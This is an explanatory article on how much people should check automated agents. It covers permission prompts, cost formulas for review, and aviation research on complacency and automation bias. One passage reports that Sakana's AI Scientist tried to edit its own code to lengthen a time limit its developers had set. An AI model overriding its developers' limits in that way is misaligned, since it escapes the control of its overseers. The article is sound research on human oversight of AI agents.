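# Do people monitor automated agents too little or too much?

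## What does it mean to monitor an agent too little or too much?

Monitoring automation means watching a machine that does a task by itself, in order to notice and correct its errors. Researchers have studied how people do this since the 1960s, largely with aircraft and power plants in mind. Office workers now do it too, because companies sell software that writes code, files expenses or analyses data with little help. People can watch such software too much and lose time for other work, or watch it too little and miss errors that may do damage.

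An agent is an automated system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. Autopilots are agents, and so are LLM agents, which run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a user who hands an agent the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting an agent's errors. A check is any act that could reveal an error, such as looking at a gauge, reading an action before approving it, or testing the finished work.

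### How a supervisor's job differs from an operator's

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, contrasts it with manual control, in which person and machine form a single loop. For example, a driver sees the car drift, turns the wheel and sees the result. Under supervisory control, a computer closes that loop through its own sensors and effectors, while the person sets the starting conditions, monitors, and makes occasional adjustments. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience.

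Attention is part of an operator's task, so a driver who stops looking at the road soon notices the effect on their driving. An overseer's attention is separate from the agent's work, which usually carries on as before when the overseer stops looking. The overseer can therefore monitor less without any immediate sign that something is missing.

LLM agents make monitoring harder in another way, because their users hand over some judgement along with the labour. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, call this delegating discretion: the agent chooses the procedure as well as carrying it out. They cite The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for running experiments automatically. When experiments ran past the time limit its developers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have shortened the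 run. Somebody who looked only at the final result could easily miss that.

### Checking before, during and after

The earliest chance to check an agent's action is before it happens, through a permission prompt, which the user can approve or refuse. Auto-approve lets the agent act without these prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, long asked for approval of each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its plans have instead sent each action to an automatic screening program since August 2026. Users can also ask Claude Code for a plan of the whole job, then edit and approve it once. This replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one, though the agent may still stray from the approved plan.

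Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Much of what these developers did before a run was meant to prevent errors. One, for example, kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Such a list can prevent an error but cannot reveal one, so it does not count as a check, whereas reading the agent's draft plan does.

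Checking during the run means following the agent's log of actions or its written reasoning, and stopping the agent when it goes wrong. The interviewed developers rarely did this, and those who did mostly skimmed, relying on rough cues such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers split work into small tasks, which finish quickly and leave little to watch. Intervening midway did not always help. One developer found that a corrected agent failed to get back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

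The developers talked most about reviewing the finished result. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another, who was building demos, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Review at this stage comes too late to prevent damage, though it can still repair it. It can also miss silent defects, which are errors that trigger no warning and pass the checks provided. Several developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which lets these defects through.

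People shift their effort between these points as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude Code usage records from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions on full auto-approve, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, but some of the rise may occur because users who approve each step can refuse at the prompt and have little need to interrupt. Either way, the interruptions suggest that experienced users still check the agent's work, which a count of approvals alone would miss.

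### The standard: two costs added together

A sensible standard for how much to check an agent is the amount that minimises the combined burden of the checks (time, delay, broken concentration) and harm from undetected errors. People under-monitor when they check less than this amount and over-monitor when they check more. A formula can calculate the amount, but people seldom know the quantities it requires.

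Passi and Singh write that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. They add that oversight becomes nominal when users can see or control too little, with users able to pause the agent but not knowing when to.

By this standard, an error that gets through does not prove under-monitoring, because the effort of catching it might have outweighed the harm it did. A record with no errors does not prove good monitoring either. Letting an agent run unsupervised may be about right for a demo, but it would be reckless on a hospital's database.

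*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of standard to a flight simulation in which participants handled several tasks, one of them automated. It works out the best pattern of looking and assigns a penalty to the pattern participants actually followed. In data from earlier experiments, the penalty was higher among people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable. A higher penalty could mean that they looked too rarely or too often, so telling which also requires comparing where they looked with where they should have looked.

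### Complacency and automation bias

Two older terms describe failures of monitoring. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Automation bias occurred with imperfect decision aids and led to both omission errors, where people fail to act because the aid raised no alarm, and commission errors, where they act on wrong advice.

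Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder that it describes as unused. A complacent overseer is answering email and never looks at the proposal. An overseer with automation bias reads the proposal and approves it because the agent called the folder unused, even though a file list on the same screen shows that a colleague edited the folder this morning. Getting the complacent overseer to look might save the folder, but the biased overseer was already looking and needs to give the file list more weight than the agent's description. The two failings overlap, and the review traces both partly to attention.

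Complacency and automation bias both differ from under-monitoring. Complacency is judged against the machine's reliability, but under-monitoring also depends on how much effort checks take and how much harm errors do. Even an unreliable agent may need few checks if its errors are trivial to undo. Deferring to the machine can also be reasonable. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues admitted to trusting the model about software libraries they had never used. The researchers count this as a sign of automation bias, but learning an unfamiliar library to check a few lines of code may take more effort than the check is worth.

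### What people say, where they look, what they catch

Studies of monitoring measure three things that are easily confused: how carefully people say they checked, how much they looked, and which errors they caught. Sheridan urged researchers to record what people do rather than what they say they do. But even a good record of how much people looked doesn't show which errors they found.

A self-report of monitoring can be true and still be weak evidence of how many faults the person would have found. One of the interviewed developers shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They said that they had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit". That may be true, but somebody so new to a language can read a faulty line carefully and see nothing wrong.

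Researchers can measure how much people look at an agent's work through eye movements, time on a page, clicks or interruptions. But people interrupt for many reasons, so a user who does it often may be vigilant or just impatient. Anthropic had its own model classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and already had enough help to go on alone in 7%.

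The most direct of these measures is the catch rate, the share of an agent's errors that the overseer detects. Calculating it requires knowing what the errors were, so researchers often use planted errors, which they insert to measure or train the people who check. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one permission prompt whose text had been changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. Different behaviours could produce this rate. One tester in seven may have read every prompt while the rest read none, or all of them may have read about one prompt in seven. Some may have read the command and misjudged it.

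A catch rate is also incomplete without a figure for false blocks, which are cases where the overseer rejects or corrects something the agent did properly. An overseer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but gets no work out of the agent.

### A thousand actions, five of them harmful

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, an agent takes 1,000 actions and 5 of them are harmful. Its error rate, the share of its actions that are wrong or harmful, is 0.5%. Each action triggers a permission prompt, which takes 30 seconds to read properly or 2 seconds to approve unread. Anyone who reads the prompt for a harmful action recognises the harm. One overseer approves every prompt unread, another reads them all, and a third reads a random tenth and approves the rest unread.

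| Overseer | Time spent | Harmful actions caught | Total cost if each miss costs 30 minutes | Total cost if each miss costs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 33 min | 0 | 3 h 3 min | 50 h 33 min |
| Reads everything | 8 h 20 min | 5 | 8 h 20 min | 8 h 20 min |
| Reads a random tenth | 1 h 20 min | 0.5 on average | 3 h 35 min | 46 h 20 min |

If a miss takes half an hour to fix, the overseer who approves everything does best of the three, and the one who reads everything is over-monitoring. If a miss takes ten hours to fix, the overseer who reads everything does best by a wide margin, and the other two are under-monitoring. The overseer who reads a tenth has a 59% chance of catching nothing.

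The example makes the careful reader look better than a real one, who would tire and sometimes block harmless actions. If this reader wrongly blocked just 1% of the 995 harmless actions, that would be about ten false blocks, twice the number of harmful actions caught. The example also makes the overseer who reads a tenth look worse than a real one, because few people would pick their tenth at random. Someone who could tell from the type of action which ones were likely to be harmful might catch all five in the same 80 minutes.

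The approval rate is the easiest number to collect, but it doesn't distinguish careful overseers from careless ones. If five of 1,000 actions are harmful, a perfect reader approves the other 995, or 99.5%. Someone who reads nothing and refuses five prompts by accident also approves 99.5%, and has about a 97.5% chance of approving all five harmful actions. An overseer who approves everything scores 100%, half a percentage point above the perfect reader. Real approval rates, such as the 97% that Anthropic reports for permission prompts in Claude Code, are ambiguous in the same way until somebody finds out which actions should have been refused.

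## How much checking would be right?

If the aim is the lowest combined cost, a single check is worth making when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of the check.

In the 1,000-action example, the error rate was 0.5%, anyone who read a permission prompt caught the error, and reading a prompt took 28 seconds longer than approving it unread. If a missed error wastes 30 minutes, reading saves an average of 9 seconds per prompt, so it isn't worth the extra 28 seconds. If a missed error wastes ten hours, reading saves an average of 3 minutes, more than six times the extra time spent reading.

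Catching an error usually saves less than the full loss it would have caused, because somebody still has to repair it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. They assume that a worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. If that takes 90 minutes, catching the error saves time only when missing it would have lost the worker more than 90 minutes.

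The rule compares checking an agent's work with trusting it, but an overseer can also discard the work. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, gives readers of research papers this third option and finds that verifying a paper is worthwhile only when its author is moderately reliable. The same holds for agents. If a correct output is worth an hour, a wrong one does ten hours of damage, and a perfect check takes 15 minutes, then checking is worthwhile when the agent is right between 25% and 97.5% of the time. Below that range, it is better to discard the work unread, and above it, to use the work unchecked.

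### Letting the checking time vary

Most checks can be longer or shorter. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, treats checking as a search. It assumes that an output contains at most one error that matters, and that an overseer who looks steadily takes κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it. The chance of missing an error after V minutes of checking is then e^(−V/κ). Checking for κ minutes leaves a 37% chance of missing it, and checking for three times as long leaves 5%.

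Three more quantities determine when to stop. Let q be the agent's error rate, c the cost in minutes of a missed error, and R the cost of repairing one that the overseer finds. After V minutes of checking, another minute helps only if the output contains an error that the overseer hasn't yet found, which has probability q × e^(−V/κ). The chance of finding such an error in the next minute is about 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R. The next minute is therefore worth

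q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ

minutes on average. This value shrinks as the check goes on, and the overseer should stop when it has fallen to one minute, which is what the minute costs. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

When an agent's error rate is below the threshold q†, even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute, so the best checking time is zero.

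Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, so q† is about 0.85%. The table applies these values to three agents, and its totals include checking, repairs and missed errors.

| Agent's error rate | Best checking time per output | Catch rate | Outputs with a missed error | Average total cost per output | Average total cost without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 min | 60 min |
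| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% | 11.6 min | 18 min |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0% | 0.5% | 3 min | 3 min |

An overseer who spent 12.3 minutes checking each output from the most reliable agent, the right amount for the least reliable one, would lose a total of 12.6 minutes per output instead of 3. That is over-monitoring, even though it would catch most of the agent's errors.

With optimal checking, 0.85% of outputs go out with a missed error, whether the agent is wrong 10% or 3% of the time. As long as checking is worthwhile, a more reliable agent speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the share of missed errors, because the overseer is right to check it less. The optimal catch rate falls from 92% to 72% as the agent's error rate drops from 10% to 3%, then to zero once checking is no longer worthwhile, so a low catch rate doesn't necessarily mean under-monitoring.

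Making errors easier to find, by contrast, reduces both checking time and missed errors. If better tests or clearer sources halve κ to 2.5 minutes, the overseer of the agent with a 10% error rate should check for 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and the share of outputs that go out with a missed error falls to 0.42%. But buyers seldom see κ. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, observes that every pilot project reports accuracy and almost none reports how detectable the errors are, though this determines the burden of review.

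### The formula's origin in submarine hunting

This mathematics comes from a field that Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces to the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and colleagues worked for the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group. Koopman (1957) set out how best to distribute a navy's limited search hours over a large sea. Lijo credits the checking formula to this work, treating the output as a single patch of sea. Under Koopman's solution, searchers leave every patch they search with the same chance of a missed target, which is why the share of missed errors in the table stays at 0.85%.

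The exponential curve suits someone scanning a long document with no idea where the error is. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, noted that it was fairly realistic in many military applications but had definite drawbacks in others. It fits badly when the overseer lacks the knowledge to recognise an error, or when the search can be finished. An overseer who has compared all ten amounts with all ten receipts, for example, gains nothing by looking longer. Lijo tried other curves and found that the logarithmic formula broke down, so the exact minutes in the table are only illustrative. The direction of the effect is more certain, because Lijo proves that for any such curve, an overseer who expects fewer errors should never check more.

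The model also leaves out false blocks, which make long checks of a reliable agent even less attractive.

### Trusting an agent too much or too little

Overseers choose how much to check based on their estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. Suppose an agent errs 10% of the time but its overseer believes it errs 1% of the time. The overseer then checks each output for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, saving 11.5 minutes. But ten times as many errors get through, which adds an average loss of 45 minutes per output. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per output, or 6.7κ.

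An overseer who expects ten times too many errors checks each output for 11.5 minutes too long. Fewer errors get through, which saves 4.5 minutes, so the net loss is 7 minutes, or 1.4κ. A tenfold underestimate shortens checking by the same 11.5 minutes, but it does more harm because losses from missed errors can grow to ten times their level under optimal checking, while an overestimate can at most eliminate them. In general, an overseer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per output, where m is below 1 for an overestimate.

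Lijo concludes that someone who must be wrong should be wrong "in the paranoid direction". That is good advice when the agent is unreliable, but it can fail when the agent is reliable. The figure of 6.7κ applies only if the trusting overseer still checks a little, which in this example requires an error rate above 8.5%. Below that rate, the trusting overseer doesn't check at all, and because checking time can't fall below zero, the overseer's loss is capped.

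| Agent's error rate | Loss per output from trusting ten times too much | Loss per output from trusting ten times too little |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.5 min | 7.0 min |
| 3% | 6.4 min | 7.0 min |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 6.4 min |

With these figures, trusting the agent too little loses more time than trusting it too much once its error rate is below about 3.1%. If a missed error loses 100 hours instead of ten, this threshold falls to about 0.3%. A general warning against over-trust is therefore too simple. As agents improve, the larger risk shifts towards over-monitoring on tasks whose errors are easy to undo, but it may remain under-monitoring for a long time on tasks where errors do serious damage.

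Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not on people. A Claude model checked short briefs that contained figures from company filings, some with a planted error. It could look up the original figures one at a time, and nine lookups covered them all. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile whenever the error rate exceeded 4.5%. The true rate was 30%. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it looked up at least one figure in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the times in the instructions, understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

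The reviewer did not spread its effort as the formula recommends. In a further set of reviews, Lijo varied the error rate and stated it truthfully, and the reviewer checked either everything or nothing in 96% of them. The experiment mainly shows that a model can do a calculation when its instructions include the prices. It provides little evidence of how human overseers would behave, because they seldom have the prices and they get bored.

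### How many clean audits before stopping?

The formula includes only the benefit that a check might catch an error in the current output. But checks also help the overseer estimate the agent's error rate, which they need to decide how much to check in future. An overseer who never checks may keep trusting an agent that has become worse.

An audit here is a check thorough enough to settle whether an output is right. If an agent's true error rate were exactly q†, the chance of k clean audits in a row would be (1 − q†)^k, which falls below 5% when k reaches about 3/q†. In the running example, an overseer needs 352 clean audits in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is low enough to stop checking. If a missed error wastes 100 hours, the overseer needs about 3,600.

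With κ at 5 minutes, even a check that catches 95% of errors takes 15 minutes, so 352 audits take 88 hours. An agent that errs 0.5% of the time should run unchecked in this example, but it has only a 17% chance of getting through 352 perfect audits without an error. The audits are worth doing only if the agent will do the same kind of work many more times.

An overseer who wants to minimise the total time lost might reasonably stop sooner, because a wrong decision about whether to check loses little time when the error rate is near the threshold. For example, ending checks on an agent whose true error rate is 1.7%, twice the threshold, loses about 1.5 minutes per output. Being 95% sure is a stricter requirement than being right on average, and it suits an overseer who doubts the estimate of c or would find it hard to start checking again.

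In one case in Lijo's own experiment, checking had become unnecessary. The AI that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so its error rate was below 2.1% with 95% confidence, well under the 4.5% at which a full check became worthwhile. A reviewer that didn't know about this record checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

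A clean record supports ending checks only for the same agent doing the same kind of task. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the count should restart from zero. The calculation also assumes that the agent works no more carefully when it expects an inspection, and that the overseer hasn't picked the easy outputs to audit.

### How often to look at a running agent

An overseer who follows an agent while it works must decide how often to look. The psychologist John Senders studied this problem in the 1960s with people watching dials. He started from a theorem in signal processing that reconstructing a wave from snapshots takes at least two snapshots per cycle. If a dial's pointer moves at frequencies of up to W cycles per second, an ideal observer should therefore look at it at least 2W times per second.

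*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested this. In an experiment he published in 1964, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The pointers' frequencies ranged from 0.08 to 0.64 cycles per second. The students' looking rate rose almost linearly with frequency (W), at 0.05 + 2.44W looks per second, slightly above the theoretical 2W.

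The fit was worse in Senders's later experiments, where five high school students watched six dials and the slope fell to 0.61. By the fitted line, the students looked at the slowest dial too often (about 0.2 times per second, when 0.06 would have been enough) and at the fastest too rarely (about 0.47 times per second, when the rule required 0.96). Senders suspected that they forgot what the slow dials showed and kept going back to them, so they looked less at the fast ones.

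Another explanation is that the students could see how fast a pointer was moving as well as where it was. In that case, one look per cycle is enough, and they were watching the fastest dial about as often as they should. But they were still looking at the slowest dial far too often, and this explanation can't account for the difference between the two sets of experiments.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and a modern eye tracker and found nearly the same line. Unlike Senders, they could also see what the pointers were doing at each moment. Students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. Departing from 2W is therefore not always a mistake, since a pointer far from the threshold and moving slowly can wait. Less sensibly, the students strayed further from the rule when the fast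 dials were at the edges of the screen, where looking took more eye movement, than when those dials were in the middle. They caught only about half of the threshold crossings.

The 2W rule describes what an observer needs to track a signal, but it leaves out the effort of looking and the harm from a missed crossing. Jaime Carbonell's model from the same decade, which Eisma and colleagues also describe, adds the harm. An instrument's risk is the chance that its pointer will cross the threshold, multiplied by the harm if it does. The risk grows after each look, and the observer should turn to the instrument with the highest risk.

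Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, described a supervisor who takes a reading, sets the controls as well as that reading allows, and then decides how long to wait before the next one. A longer wait saves readings but leaves the controls on outdated settings. The supervisor can calculate in advance how much a reading would improve the settings, averaged over its possible values, and choose the wait that gives the best overall payoff.

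In a simpler case than Sheridan's, a look takes 1 minute, the agent goes off course once in 450 minutes of running, and each minute it spends off course takes a minute to undo. If the overseer looks every T minutes, looking takes 1/T minutes per minute of running. An agent that goes off course runs on for T/2 minutes on average before the next look, so undoing errors takes T/900 minutes per minute of running. The total time spent looking and undoing errors is smallest when T is 30 minutes. The best interval grows with the square root of the average time between errors, so an agent that goes off course a quarter as often needs a look every hour.

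Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared how often people sampled a randomly varying signal with how often they should have. Participants had to predict the signal, and were charged for each sample and penalized for being wrong. They tended to avoid long gaps between samples even when long gaps were best, so they sampled more than they needed to. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later argued that complacency, too, should be judged against an optimal rate of checking.

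### What overseers seldom know

All of these calculations need an error rate. A vendor's accuracy figure comes from the vendor's tasks, and an agent that handles routine invoices well may do badly on foreign ones. The overseer's own audits give a better estimate, but lower error rates take more audits to establish, as the count of 352 shows.

The loss from a missed error is often harder to estimate, but a rough idea may be enough. Rearranging the formula shows that checking is worthwhile when this loss is greater than R + κ/q. With κ and R as before, the threshold is 1 hour for an agent that errs 10% of the time, about 3 hours at 3%, and about 17 hours at 0.5%. Many overseers could say whether a missed error would lose them more or less than 17 hours, even if they couldn't give a figure.

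Rare disasters make this judgement less reliable. If one missed error in a thousand destroys something that takes 10,000 hours to rebuild, such disasters add ten hours to the average time lost per missed error, yet an overseer might work for years without seeing one. Missed errors also often harm somebody other than the overseer, such as the colleague or client who later relies on the work. An overseer who has to do the checking but isn't harmed by the errors may check less than the organisation needs, even if that choice is sensible for them.

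Finally, the formula treats errors as independent. An agent that misreads an exchange rate may repeat the mistake in fifty expense claims. One check could expose all fifty errors, so it is worth far more than the formula implies. But fifty clean claims that share one exchange rate are weaker evidence of reliability than fifty unrelated ones. Lijo concedes a similar weakness in the 140 clean briefs, which came from only 20 sets of filings.

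Shared errors matter most when the overseer relies on second opinions. Three reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will together miss 0.8% if their mistakes are independent, but the full 20% if they all miss the same ones. Kuhle considers a related case in which readers rely on the majority view of a large body of papers. If careful authors are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right as long as fewer than 37.5% of the papers have answers copied from the same AI. Above that share, the majority is wrong whenever the AI is. Using a different AI as the reviewer may not make the errors independent. Kuhle cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time.

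## What did experiments with earlier automation find?

Most experiments on monitoring count the failures people catch, and fewer record where people look. The best-known experiments, from Raja Parasuraman's laboratory in the early 1990s, showed that people can miss many failures of an automated system, but researchers still disagree about whether those people were looking too little.

### A flight simulation with one automated task

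Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a simple flight simulation over four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept a drifting target centred and managed the fuel supply by hand, while a program monitored the aircraft's gauges for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the program missed. The program's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching far fewer of the missed malfunctions than those with varying reliability.

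*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure in more detail for an experiment of the same design with 24 adults. The pointers on four gauges fluctuated around the centre, and 16 times in each ten-minute block a fault shifted one of them off centre. If the program detected the fault, a red light came on and the program corrected it within four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault cleared by itself. The program missed two faults per block at high reliability (87.5%) and seven at low reliability (56.25%).

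The group with varying reliability caught more than 80% of the failures after the fourth block. The detection rate of the group with constant reliability stayed low, and the gap widened over the blocks. The rarity of failures doesn't explain the low rate. In the constant group, people whose program was always poor faced seven failures in every block, more than the varying group's average of 4.5, yet they did no better than people whose program was always good.

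The researchers based their explanation on work by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. The design of the task may also have contributed, because an unnoticed fault went away after ten seconds, so participants who had stopped looking got little sign that they were missing anything.

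In the last 20 minutes, the team switched the program off without warning, so participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant group then caught more than before, but still fewer than the varying group.

The 1993 paper also tested people whose only task was to monitor. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. So people could recognise the faults, and the tedium of a half-hour session did not make them miss many. People had trouble detecting failures when they had to do other work while watching the gauges.

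The researchers recorded key presses and not eye movements, so these experiments directly show only that people missed failures. But the comparison between groups is indirect evidence that the constant group looked too little. All participants were told to focus on tracking and fuel while supervising the program and correcting what it missed. The varying group caught far more failures, and its tracking and fuel management were not significantly worse. This suggests that the constant group could have caught more failures without doing much worse on the other tasks, although with only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest loss.

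### When failures almost never happen

A program that misses one malfunction in eight would be unacceptable in a real cockpit, so Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic levels of reliability. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring was worse when the system was more reliable, when the display was more demanding to read, and when participants had more experience with the system.

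As reliability rose, trust rose and monitoring declined. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation that reports two closely matching studies, Bailey (2004) found that people who said they trusted and used automation more were also worse monitors overall. This is a correlation, so trust could lead to poor monitoring, or poor monitoring could lead to trust. Someone who misses failures sees a machine that appears to work perfectly, and so has good reason to trust it.

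An experiment with a nearly perfect system supports this. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, overlooking one target and raising one false alarm. Only 34% of participants noticed the overlooked target, while 67% noticed the false alarm. Participants who missed the errors trusted the system more afterwards, and those who detected them trusted it less.

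Misses are harder to catch than false alarms because they give the overseer no cue to check. An overseer who looks only when the automation reports something can catch every false alarm and still catch no misses.

Sibley and colleagues also tracked eye movements. People who detected the failures spent longer looking at the centre feed and switched to it more often. This doesn't show that the others looked too little, because with two errors in 40 minutes, it might be sensible to ignore the feeds for a while if there was something better to do. Similarly, Bailey and Scerbo's studies show that monitoring gets worse as reliability rises, but the cost standard also calls for fewer checks of a more reliable system. The studies don't show that monitoring falls further than it should.

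In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. The experts studied included pilots and air traffic controllers. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. But much of the review's evidence for complacency consists of failures that people didn't catch, and critics had already questioned whether missed failures were enough to show complacency.

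### Can a good monitor miss failures?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that a missed failure is not enough to show that a person was complacent. A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so they will miss some failures even with the best possible pattern of looking. To show complacency, a researcher must show that the person looked less often than they should have.

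In Parasuraman's flight task, each fault lasted ten seconds. Suppose a participant recognises every fault they see, but tracking and fuel management leave them time to glance at the gauges only every 20 seconds. They will catch about half of the faults. A participant who can glance only every 30 seconds will catch about a third. Both might be dividing their attention as well as anyone could.

Moray developed the idea of an optimal rate of looking in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003), which sorts overseers by how often they look. Complacent overseers look less often than is optimal, sceptical ones look more often, and eutactic ones (from the Greek for "well ordered") look at about the optimal rate. Missed failures alone don't show which category an overseer is in, because a eutactic overseer can still miss some and a complacent one can, by luck, miss none.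 If the optimal rate takes account of both the effort of looking and the harm from missed failures, complacent overseers monitor too little and sceptical ones too much.

Moray and Inagaki also objected that the term "complacent" can be unfair to operators. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent means "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be at fault. Investigators use the term freely. The article reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined accidents and incidents involving track workers back to 2005 and classified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them. Because the sample includes only accidents and incidents, it can't show how the same workers behaved on other days, or whether more careful workers would have had fewer accidents.

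In the flight-simulation model of *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, the best pattern of looking was the same whatever the automation's reliability. A simple calculation with Parasuraman's ten-second faults shows how this can happen, even though less reliable automation would seem to need more checks. If glances are at least ten seconds apart, each one has a 1 in 60 chance of catching any given fault in a ten-minute block. A glance therefore catches one-thirtieth of a fault on average when there are two faults per block, and about one-ninth when there are seven. This average is the same for every glance, from the first to the sixtieth. If it is worth glancing at all when there are two faults, and glances don't become more disruptive as they multiply, the best rate is one every ten seconds. The best rate is the same with seven faults,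 because looking more often would catch no additional faults.

The participants with constant, highly reliable automation, who received the higher penalties in this model, became more efficient over time. The paper argues that this doesn't fit complacency, which should grow as people get used to a reliable machine. Perhaps these participants were complacent at first and slowly improved, but that would be hard to reconcile with Parasuraman's account, in which the gap between constant and varying reliability grew. The finding that people monitor steady automation poorly seems well supported, but the explanation for it is less so.

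### Recording which information people opened

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) answered Moray and Inagaki more directly in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. They had 24 people operate a simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. Participants could verify the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. The researchers knew which readings each diagnosis required, so they could compare those with the readings participants opened, without waiting for the aid to be wrong.

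The participants checked too little to verify the aid's diagnoses properly. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had checked least. But incomplete checking didn't always lead to this error, so counting errors alone would have missed some of the complacency.

The experiment also tested a kind of training. Some participants had experienced the aid failing during practice, while others had only been told that it could fail. The first group opened more of the readings they needed. However, they still didn't verify everything, and the training didn't reliably prevent them from following wrong advice.

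This is better evidence that people monitor too little than a count of missed failures would be. The study showed that people checked less than they needed to in order to know whether the aid was right. But such complete verification isn't always worth the effort, so the study doesn't show that they checked too little once the effort of checking is weighed against the harm from errors.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review discusses people who accepted a wrong diagnosis even after opening all the information they needed. These people were not complacent by Moray's definition, because they had looked. They had either discounted what they saw or not taken it in.

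Eye tracking can measure where people look when the information is already on the screen. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They divided their attention roughly equally among the three throughout the experiment. They failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse under high workload.

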